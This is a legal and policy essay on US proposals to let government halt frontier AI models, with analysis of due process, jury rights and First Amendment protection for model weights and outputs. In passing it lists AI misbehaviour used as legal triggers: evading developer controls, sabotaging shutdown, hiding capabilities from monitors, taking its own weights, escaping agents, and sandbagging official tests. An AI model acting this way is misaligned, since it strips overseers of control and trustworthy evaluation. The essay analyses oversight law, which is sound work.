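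Illinois and California also have to follow their own constitutions, and some states limit private delegation more strictly than the federal courts do. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation tax cotton growers to pay for killing boll weevils. One factor the court considered was whether the foundation had a financial interest that conflicted with its public role. That factor would weigh against an auditor that depends on developers for its income if a state gave it the power to decide which developers had broken the law.

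## Who may block or halt a model, and how

An auditor can report a dangerous model but cannot stop it, and none of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop one. California and New York lawmakers considered banning the release of dangerous models but left the bans out of the final laws. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models using export controls, which exist mainly to keep technology away from foreign adversaries.

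Several federal proposals would create a power specifically to block or halt AI models. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. The weaker ones would let a model stay available until the government shows that it is dangerous, while the stronger ones would keep it off the market until the government allows it.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who decides | If the government does nothing |
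|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | The model stays available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security secretary | The model stays available |
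| SAFE AI Act draft | "Serious and immediate danger"; it also sets binding standards | Federal government | The developer may proceed if it meets the standards |
| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capabilities | Government, relying partly on outside testers | A new model must still wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build another |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Federal government | The model stays unreleased |
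| Jayapal's charters | Before release of a high-risk system; by inspectors' order afterwards | Congress or a new authority for charters; federal officials for systems | A high-risk system stays unreleased |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Permanently for superintelligence; until federal rules exist for other advanced AI | Congress, in the statute itself | Development stays illegal |

### Emergency powers

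Anthropic's draft bill would make it hardest for the government to halt a model. Commerce officials could not halt one themselves even if they had concluded that it posed an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. They would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas would apparently not qualify. The government would normally have to prove its case, as it does when seeking an injunction, and a developer that disobeyed the judge would be in contempt of court.

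Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from officials with a grudge, and it need not be slow, since courts can issue temporary orders within hours. The narrow trigger is the bigger weakness. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

Under the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model without a judge's approval. The secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A final order would then require a written finding with its factual basis.

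Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027, and it takes effect at once. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it makes the request on that day, the secretary has until 10 April to decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. If the secretary issues a final order on 12 April, that order lasts until 11 July, and the secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

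The developer could not ask the D.C. district court to set aside the order until it became final. The court could then do so only if the order was arbitrary or unlawful, a lenient test that mostly requires the secretary to have considered the evidence and explained the decision rationally. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one. The bill sets no start date for these powers, so they would apply from enactment, a year before the first safety frameworks were due.

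The July text of the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this definition covers a present risk of a disaster that could be years away. A secretary could then halt a model that had a 1% chance of someday helping to cause a pandemic. The developer would reply that the word "imminent" adds nothing unless the disaster itself is close. Congress should specify whether the disaster must be imminent or only the risk of it.

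The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the secretary has published methods for making one. A secretary who publishes no methods therefore has less to prove. Requiring the department to publish methods by a fixed date would remove that advantage.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official at another agency could give a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, and use export controls as before. The letter that halted Anthropic's models in June gave no specific reason. A developer could sue, but it would have to prove that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

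Trahan's tougher outline of 19 November would keep a federal power to block dangerous models, but the July bill is still the only version before the House. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

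The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act on smaller incidents. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities from monitors, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The Homeland Security secretary would first have to determine that such an incident had occurred. Any order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by making the company disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. Companies would have to build and maintain the means to carry out such orders, and preserve the model's weights and records after an order.

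The bill's coverage is much narrower than its triggers. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and bring in at least $500 million a year. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test. The FRONTIER Act covers internal tests, but the commerce secretary would have had to find that the escaped agents posed a present risk of a disaster as large as the statute requires, and OpenAI could have disputed that finding.

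### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE AI Act draft provides for government testing, binding safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities may grow, all of which would apply before any emergency. It also includes an emergency authority, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as a "targeted" power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The office says that violations would bring civil penalties. Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment.

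Binding standards make enforcement easier because the government only has to show that a developer broke a rule. If a standard required two independent ways to shut down every agent, an inspector could check for them without estimating the chance of a disaster. A limit on capability growth is harder to write because it requires a measure of capability that stays reliable as models improve. A developer could also keep a model's score down by training it to do badly on the official tests.

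Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November would instead make developers wait before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and safeguards that keep up with capabilities. Authorities could block releases that pose unacceptable risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The outline goes much further than the draft bill his company gave Congress, but it has not yet been written as statutory text.

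The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. The wait would last 60 to 90 days and apply to models significantly more capable than their predecessors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of the plan, says a qualified agency could extend it.

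If a developer takes *T* days to build each model with the help of the previous one, and must then wait *W* days, it can complete 365 / (*T* + *W*) models a year.

| Time to build each model | Models a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait matters most when AI makes development very fast. With a 60-day wait, no developer could complete more than about six models a year in this way, however quickly it built them. But if the time to build a model fell from 120 days to ten, the pace would still more than double. The number of models also doesn't measure how much better each one is. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar criticism, telling TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that Amodei's plan would let the industry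 get "dangerously close to the line", Common Dreams reports.

A developer might avoid some of the delay by using its previous model during the wait, or by alternating between two projects. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of this wait that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker. The exemption makes sense, but a better way to train obedient agents may also be a better way to train capable ones. A statute would have to define what counts as helping to build a successor, and embedded evaluators would probably have to check whether a model's work qualified.

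### Approval, charters and a ban

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a model's release. Schiff doubts that companies will restrain themselves, because there is "just too much profit motive" and the industry faces a collective action problem (quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to tests run by the Energy Department before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

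A slow or understaffed agency will miss dangerous models if the government needs evidence to halt them, and will delay safe ones if developers need approval to release them. An approval rule also requires the developer to supply the evidence, which makes sense because the developer knows the model best. Drug companies must similarly show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective. But a drug trial measures effects on patients who resemble future patients, whereas a model may behave differently once people connect it to new tools. To limit delays, a drafter could give the agency a deadline, let it extend the deadline once with written reasons, and specify what happens if the agency still hasn't decided.

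A framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released on 1 October would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would approve charters for companies worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would grant them to smaller ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and win approval before releasing them. Inspectors could later order a shutdown directly. Executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

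The framework is not a bill, so it has no start date, and it does not define "AI company". The congressional vote is its least practical part. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can change legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Each large company would therefore need its own statute every ten years. A filibuster or a veto could close a safe company, and a company with enough support in Congress might get a charter despite a poor safety record. The framework could avoid these problems by having the new authority grant every charter.

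Giving officials so much control also carries risks. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about making AI trustworthy but did not discuss the officials who would hold the kill switch. The complaint applies more strongly to Jayapal's charters, because the authority in her plan could close a whole company. Published criteria and quick court review would reduce the risks under either plan.

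The Sanders-Casar bill leaves officials the least discretion. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. No official would have to show that a particular model was dangerous. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence, which could be up to 20 years, would have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had broken the ban, so most cases would depend on the definition of superintelligence. Because the pause would last until Congress and the new department had written the regulations, opponents of AI would have a reason to delay them.

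### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that halting a model for 30 days costs $2 billion, and that the developer uses the time to halve the risk of a $1 trillion accident. If *p* is the chance of the accident without the delay, the expected saving is *p* × $500 billion. This exceeds the cost of the delay when *p* is above 0.4%.

More generally, the delay is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *H*), where *C* is the cost of the delay, *r* is the share of the risk it removes and *H* is the harm. The figures below are all invented.

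| Case | Cost of delay | Share of risk removed | Harm | Delay pays if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $2 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.4% |
| Cheaper delay | $500 million | 50% | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Costlier delay | $10 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| Developer fixes little | $2 billion | 10% | $1 trillion | 2% |
| Developer fixes nearly everything | $2 billion | 90% | $1 trillion | 0.22% |
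| Smaller accident | $2 billion | 50% | $100 billion | 4% |
| Larger accident | $2 billion | 50% | $10 trillion | 0.04% |
| Smallest damage the statutes count | $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion | Never |

The cost of the delay should be measured as the loss to society. If customers switch to an equally good rival for a month, the developer may lose $2 billion while the country loses much less. If the delay holds up a medical discovery, the country may lose more than the developer does. The share of risk removed depends on what happens during the 30 days. It is close to zero if the developer has already published the weights, or if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the following week.

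The last row shows a problem with the $1 billion threshold. A delay that costs $2 billion and halves the risk isn't worth imposing to prevent a $1 billion accident, even if the accident is otherwise certain. The harm would have to exceed $4 billion. A law with a $1 billion trigger should therefore allow cheaper measures, such as blocking one capability or one group of users. The FRONTIER Act permits such partial restrictions, but only the Kill Switch Act, according to Anadolu, requires officials to match the order to the danger.

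Officials also can't measure *p* as precisely as they would need to. No existing test can distinguish a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.8% chance, yet under the starting assumptions the delay is worthwhile at 0.8% but not at 0.2%. Officials will instead act on warning signs, and the legal standard determines how strong those signs must be.

Suppose there are 1,000 model releases over many years. Ten each have a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion accident, and the other 990 are safe. Under a strict "imminent" standard, officials gather enough evidence in time to halt only one of the ten, and never halt a safe model. Under a looser standard, they halt eight of the ten but also some safe models.

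| Standard | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Cost of delays | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | 1 | 0 | $2 billion | $50 billion | $48 billion |
| Looser, with false alarms for 10% of safe models | 8 | 99 | $214 billion | $400 billion | $186 billion |
| Looser, with false alarms for 20% of safe models | 8 | 198 | $412 billion | $400 billion | −$12 billion |

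The strict standard misses most of the danger because strong evidence is usually available only late. A model that could help make a pathogen may look harmless until someone uses it, and by then a halt prevents little harm. The looser standard does much better if tests are reasonably accurate, even though more than nine in ten of the models it halts are safe. If the false alarm rate doubles, however, the looser standard becomes worse than doing nothing. A legislature that adopts it should therefore pay for better tests.

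The same arithmetic supports starting with short, partial restrictions and requiring stronger evidence to extend them. The FRONTIER Act's two stages follow this pattern. The Act could go further by requiring only a "substantial" risk for a provisional order and an "imminent" risk for the 90-day order.

### Notice and a hearing

Apart from any free speech claim, a developer could argue that a halt order denied it due process. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without fair procedures, usually notice and a chance to be heard. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states.

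In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set the test for how much procedure the government owes. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting an oral hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of that procedure. It held that a written exchange before the benefits stopped and a full hearing afterwards were enough.

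For a halt order, the first two factors favor the developer. At the rate in the example, it could lose $3 billion in 45 days, and the risk of a mistake is high. But the government's interest in preventing mass death is about as strong as any interest can be. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

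A delay in reviewing the order after it takes effect is easier to challenge. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but held that the state had to provide a prompt one afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank president, partly because a grand jury had already indicted him.

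The FRONTIER Act's wait of up to 40 days for a decision falls between these cases. A referral from an independent verification organization would provide some of the outside confirmation that the indictment provided in *Mallen*, but the secretary could act without one. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer. Congress could strengthen the bill by requiring a preliminary hearing within a week, held by an official who had no part in the order. It could also let a court suspend a provisional order that had no reasonable basis.

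Export controls give developers much less procedural protection. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual court review of agency action. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in August that the administration was blocking frontier releases on "unspecified criteria" (ARI (2026)). The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the delay of OpenAI's model fit that description. ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting deployment, limited to the most serious cases.

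A rule that applies to a whole class of companies needs no individual hearings. The Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that people affected by a general rule must normally rely on the political process. This principle would help the government defend Amodei's waiting period and the Sanders-Casar pause. A developer applying for its first approval would also have a weaker claim than one whose released model the government shuts down, because the applicant would not yet hold a permission that officials could take away.

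### Juries and civil penalties

The Seventh Amendment limits how federal agencies impose fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury trial in federal court, because the claim resembled an ordinary fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish.

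The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem. To obtain civil penalties, the attorney general must sue in federal court, where the developer could ask for a jury. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury would decide whether the developer had violated the order, and the judge could set the amount of the penalty. The order needs no jury because a command to stop using a model resembles an injunction, which judges have always issued without one.

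A law that let a new AI agency impose fines itself would be riskier. The agency could argue that safety duties for AI developers have no equivalent in the old common law, which was the Court's reason for allowing workplace safety fines without a jury in *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977). But a charge that a developer lied about its tests would closely resemble Jarkesy's case. The SAFE AI Act and the charter framework can avoid the argument by sending penalty cases to court. The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, though most state constitutions have their own jury guarantees.

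The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty has a different flaw. If a provisional order expired without a final order replacing it, a person could still face prison for having violated it, but the bill would give nobody a way to test whether the order had been lawful. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable emergency power over new drugs in *Touby v. United States* (1991), but it relied on the defendant's ability to challenge the emergency order at trial. Adding one sentence to the bill to preserve that defense would fix this flaw.

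### How clearly Congress must give the power

An agency can halt a model only if Congress has authorized it to. Under the major questions doctrine, that authorization must be clear when the agency's decision has great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a provision on pollution controls to push power companies from coal toward gas and renewable energy.

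This rule could defeat attempts to base AI licensing on older laws. Suppose the Commerce Department announced that every frontier model needed an export license before release because a foreign national would eventually use it. A developer could argue that Congress wrote the export laws to control what leaves the country and who receives it, and never decided to license a domestic industry. The June order against Anthropic is easier to defend because it addressed access by foreign nationals, even though the company had to disable the models for everyone.

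The FRONTIER Act would meet the doctrine's main requirement because it expressly lets the secretary suspend training, release and internal use. A law that only told an agency to set "appropriate safety standards" might not let the agency cap the growth of capabilities. If the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want such a cap, they should name that power in the text and specify what the agency must measure.

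A statute may clearly grant a power but leave its limits unclear. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the commerce secretary read "present or impending" to include a disaster ten years away, a court would owe the secretary's reasoning respect but would not have to accept the reading.

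Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give agencies more discretion by expressly telling them in a statute to define a term or fill in details. Courts will then ask only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned well. Congress could fix the casualty and damage figures itself and direct the Commerce Department to define by regulation which test results indicate an imminent risk. Developers would know the criteria in advance, and the department could revise them as models changed.

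When Congress gives an agency power to block a model, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a requirement the Supreme Court has applied leniently since the 1930s. In *Touby*, the Court upheld an emergency drug power because the statute required an "imminent hazard to the public safety" and listed factors for the attorney general to consider. The FRONTIER Act's definition, which includes numbers and causes, is at least as specific. Under current precedent, courts would probably uphold even a bill that let an agency reject any model it considered contrary to the public interest, but several justices want a stricter rule. Such a bill would also make it easier for officials to reject a model for its politics, which would be much harder to defend if releasing a model counts as speech.

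## When restricting a model restricts speech

Whether releasing a model counts as speech depends partly on what the government restricts. A law may restrict publishing code or model weights, the answers a model gives, or training and running the model. Requiring a developer to encrypt its weights does not limit what anyone can say, but a ban on chatbots criticizing the governor would be censorship on almost any view. Most proposed safety rules fall between these two examples.

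A judge first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it doesn't, the rule is ordinary economic regulation and needs only a rational basis. If it does, the judge chooses a level of scrutiny, and the government can still win. Courts haven't settled either question for frontier models, so lawyers argue from cases about encryption, DVDs, guns and therapy.

### Publishing code and weights

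Advocates of open models often argue that "code is speech", a slogan that grew out of three appeals court decisions between 1999 and 2001. Judge Krause (2026) reviewed all three in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for 3D-printed guns, and found that they support a narrower claim.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Under export controls on encryption, the State Department refused to let him share the program or a paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him. It held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The panel gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024)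 points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the decision has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then settled.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. But the court also said that code makes machines do things, and that courts could weigh this under intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption export rules would survive that scrutiny.

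*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government. A website had posted software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and the Second Circuit upheld an order to take it down. The court accepted that programmers can learn from both source code and object code. But Congress had restricted the software because it could unlock a DVD, regardless of any ideas it contained, and the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny. A state could therefore successfully defend a restriction on model weights even if a court found that the weights are expressive.

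The gun case began in 2018, when New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, argued that all computer code is protected speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit disagreed. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". To decide whether code is covered, a court must consider its type, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

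The company lost because its complaint did not explain these things, and it had turned down a chance to add them. The court therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. Its ruling binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, but not in the three states with frontier AI laws. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", and claims that the appeals courts now disagree. According to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first declined to respond, then filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court asked for a response. If the Court takes the case, its answer could matter more for open-weight models than anything now before Congress.

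### Are weights more like a program or a machine?

Rozenshtein argues that weights fall well outside even a generous reading of the code cases. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas training produces weights, which are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret by reading them. Weights are mainly used to make a computer turn an input into an output.

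He also borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor, to answer the argument that people can learn from weights. The best way to learn how a padlock works is to take one apart, but that doesn't make selling padlocks a form of speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover every object and act that people can learn from.

In a comment to the Commerce Department that Rozenshtein quotes, supporters of open models led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and some of that research requires the file. Rozenshtein considers comparing weights to scientific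 data, such as raw seismograph output, but answers that people mainly use weights to run the model. He is surely right about most downloads. But under Krause's approach, a laboratory that shared weights with other researchers, along with notes on what to look for inside them, would have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company that posted them for anyone to use.

A stronger reply is based on users' rights. Almost nobody reads a video game's object code, but the Supreme Court held in *Brown* that California could not ban the sale of violent games to minors. Banning the file would have had the same effect as banning the game. If a model's answers have similar protection, a ban on distributing the weights may violate the rights of people who want to run the model. Rozenshtein accepts this possibility but notes that most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. That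 answer is weaker for a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company, or for someone who wants to modify the model. Rozenshtein also accepts that a person might publish weights to protest AI regulation, though he thinks the government could usually still restrict their publication.

A court would probably not treat every file of weights as speech. It is much harder to predict whether a court would ignore users' speech interests, because that depends on whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs.

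### A model's outputs

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson set out the main case for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that the company speaks through its choices about how the model will answer, and that users have a right to receive the answers and use them in their own writing. They do not claim that the model itself has rights. The Supreme Court relied on Americans' right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court did not ask whether the foreign senders had rights.

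*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) also draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that social media platforms exercise editorial judgment when they select posts for their feeds. Barthold argues that AI companies make comparable choices when they select training data and set a model's objectives and guardrails.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the other side. Salib (2024) begins with Benjamin Wittes's remark that ChatGPT and similar systems are "the first machines with First Amendment rights", and concludes that speech is protected only if it is a communication from a protected speaker. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which argued in 2024 that SB 1047 was constitutional, notes that ChatGPT may tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even if the user and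 everyone at OpenAI disagree. The company built a system that can say nearly anything, so it is hard to call each answer the company's message.

Salib thinks outputs still have some protection. He compares AI to listening and to loudspeakers, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than speech itself. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) go further in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that models have no intentions, that their outputs are therefore not speech, and that users cannot claim a right to receive speech that does not exist.

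That last step is hard to accept, because if users had no rights at all, a legislature could order every chatbot to praise the governor and stop mentioning her opponents. The Lawfare article, which takes a view close to Salib's, agrees that courts should strike down a law barring AI systems from criticizing the government. *Lamont* doesn't settle the question, because people wrote the propaganda in that case. But a court that wanted to protect users could rely on it, and probably would if the outputs were political.

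A company's own free-speech claim is weakest for the outputs that safety laws target. If a developer trains its model to recommend vaccination, a court could trace that answer to the company's decision, and a law forbidding it would suppress the company's opinion. But if the developer trains the model to refuse requests for nerve gas recipes and a user tricks it into giving one, the company never wanted to say that, so banning the output does not restrict the company's speech. The only remaining claim is the user's right to receive the recipe, which few judges will be eager to protect.

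### Justice Barrett's question and the Garcia ruling

Justice Amy Coney Barrett was one of only five justices who joined the *Moody* majority in full, so her separate opinion matters a good deal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes her example of people who decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them. In her view, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows users whatever they will like. The article also quotes her example of a platform that hands "the reins to an AI tool" and asks it to remove hateful content, in which case the AI, rather than a person, may have made the choice.

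Three other justices, Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, regarded the majority's discussion of editorial rights in *Moody* as nonbinding, and Huddleston (2026) warns that lower courts now disagree about how to read the case. Illinois has already relied on a question that *Moody* left open. In a suit against TikTok, the state argued that the app's recommendations aim only to keep people watching, and a judge let the claims proceed, according to JOLT Digest. A developer that wants protection for its model's answers should therefore be ready to show which human decisions shaped them. This will be harder for less predictable models.

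The best-known ruling on chatbot speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character Technologies' chatbot. The company moved to dismiss the case, comparing its AI characters with characters in video games. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reports, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

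Conway's ruling was less final than the title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) suggests. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the case can continue. Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and explains that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, whose author believes that the First Amendment protects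 chatbot output, also treats the question as unresolved.

### Training and running a model

Much less has been written about training. Barthold's view implies that choosing training data is an editorial decision. A developer could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court described creating information as speech. Krause argues that this remark was not part of the Court's holding.

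A better guide may be *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which a New York prosecutor sued to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure because the suit targeted conduct unrelated to books. A limit on training above 10^26 operations, or a rule that agents must run on isolated computers, similarly applies regardless of what the model would output. A developer could reply that such a limit singles out companies that produce information, as the tax on ink and paper did in *Minneapolis Star*. That might persuade a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, but probably nothing stricter.

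A ban on training with virology papers would be different because it depends on the subject of the papers. The state could still defend it, but would need evidence that each kind of data it bans gives a model dangerous skills.

Running a model is often conduct rather than speech. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the break-in is still conduct even though the agent sent messages to carry it out. Krause notes that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate a programmer's freedom of expression.

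### How a court chooses the test

The usual starting point is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. Under *O'Brien*, when a rule aimed at conduct also burdens expression, the government must have the power to make the rule and an important interest behind it. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must restrict no more expression than the interest requires, though it doesn't have to be the mildest rule possible. Lawfare's article compares AI safety rules to a ban on fires during a drought, which a state may enforce even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

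*TikTok v. Garland* helps a government defend a law meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened. The challengers argued that China was unlikely to make the company hand over Americans' data. The Court replied that legislators often have to act on forecasts, and it gave weight to Congress's judgment about national security. It also treated the law as content-neutral, because Congress's reason for it did not depend on what anyone posted. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and a foreign adversary's control of an app is very different from an American company's control of a model it has trained.

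In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. The law applied to sites because of their content, which would normally mean strict scrutiny, but the Court used intermediate scrutiny because minors had no right to see the material and adults could still get it after proving their age. A state might argue by analogy that nobody has a right to instructions for killing thousands of people, and that qualified scientists could still get them after proving who they are. But the Court relied on long-standing limits on what children may see, and there is no equally settled rule for dangerous technical information.

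The closest case on dangerous information is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A federal law barred support for foreign terrorist groups, including training and expert advice. The challengers wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that this teaching was conduct and asked the Court to apply the *O'Brien* test. The Court refused, because whether the challengers broke the law depended on what they said to the group. It still upheld the law under a more demanding standard, deferring to Congress and the executive branch on how such training could help terrorists.

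The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* makes it harder for a state to defend a restriction on speech by calling the speech conduct. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talked with her clients, challenged the ban. Lower courts described her work as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. The Supreme Court ruled for her 8–1 on 31 March 2026. A state can treat a burden on speech as incidental when the speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, or when the reason for the rule is unrelated to the speech's content. Colorado's law met neither condition, and it allowed one point of view while forbidding the other.

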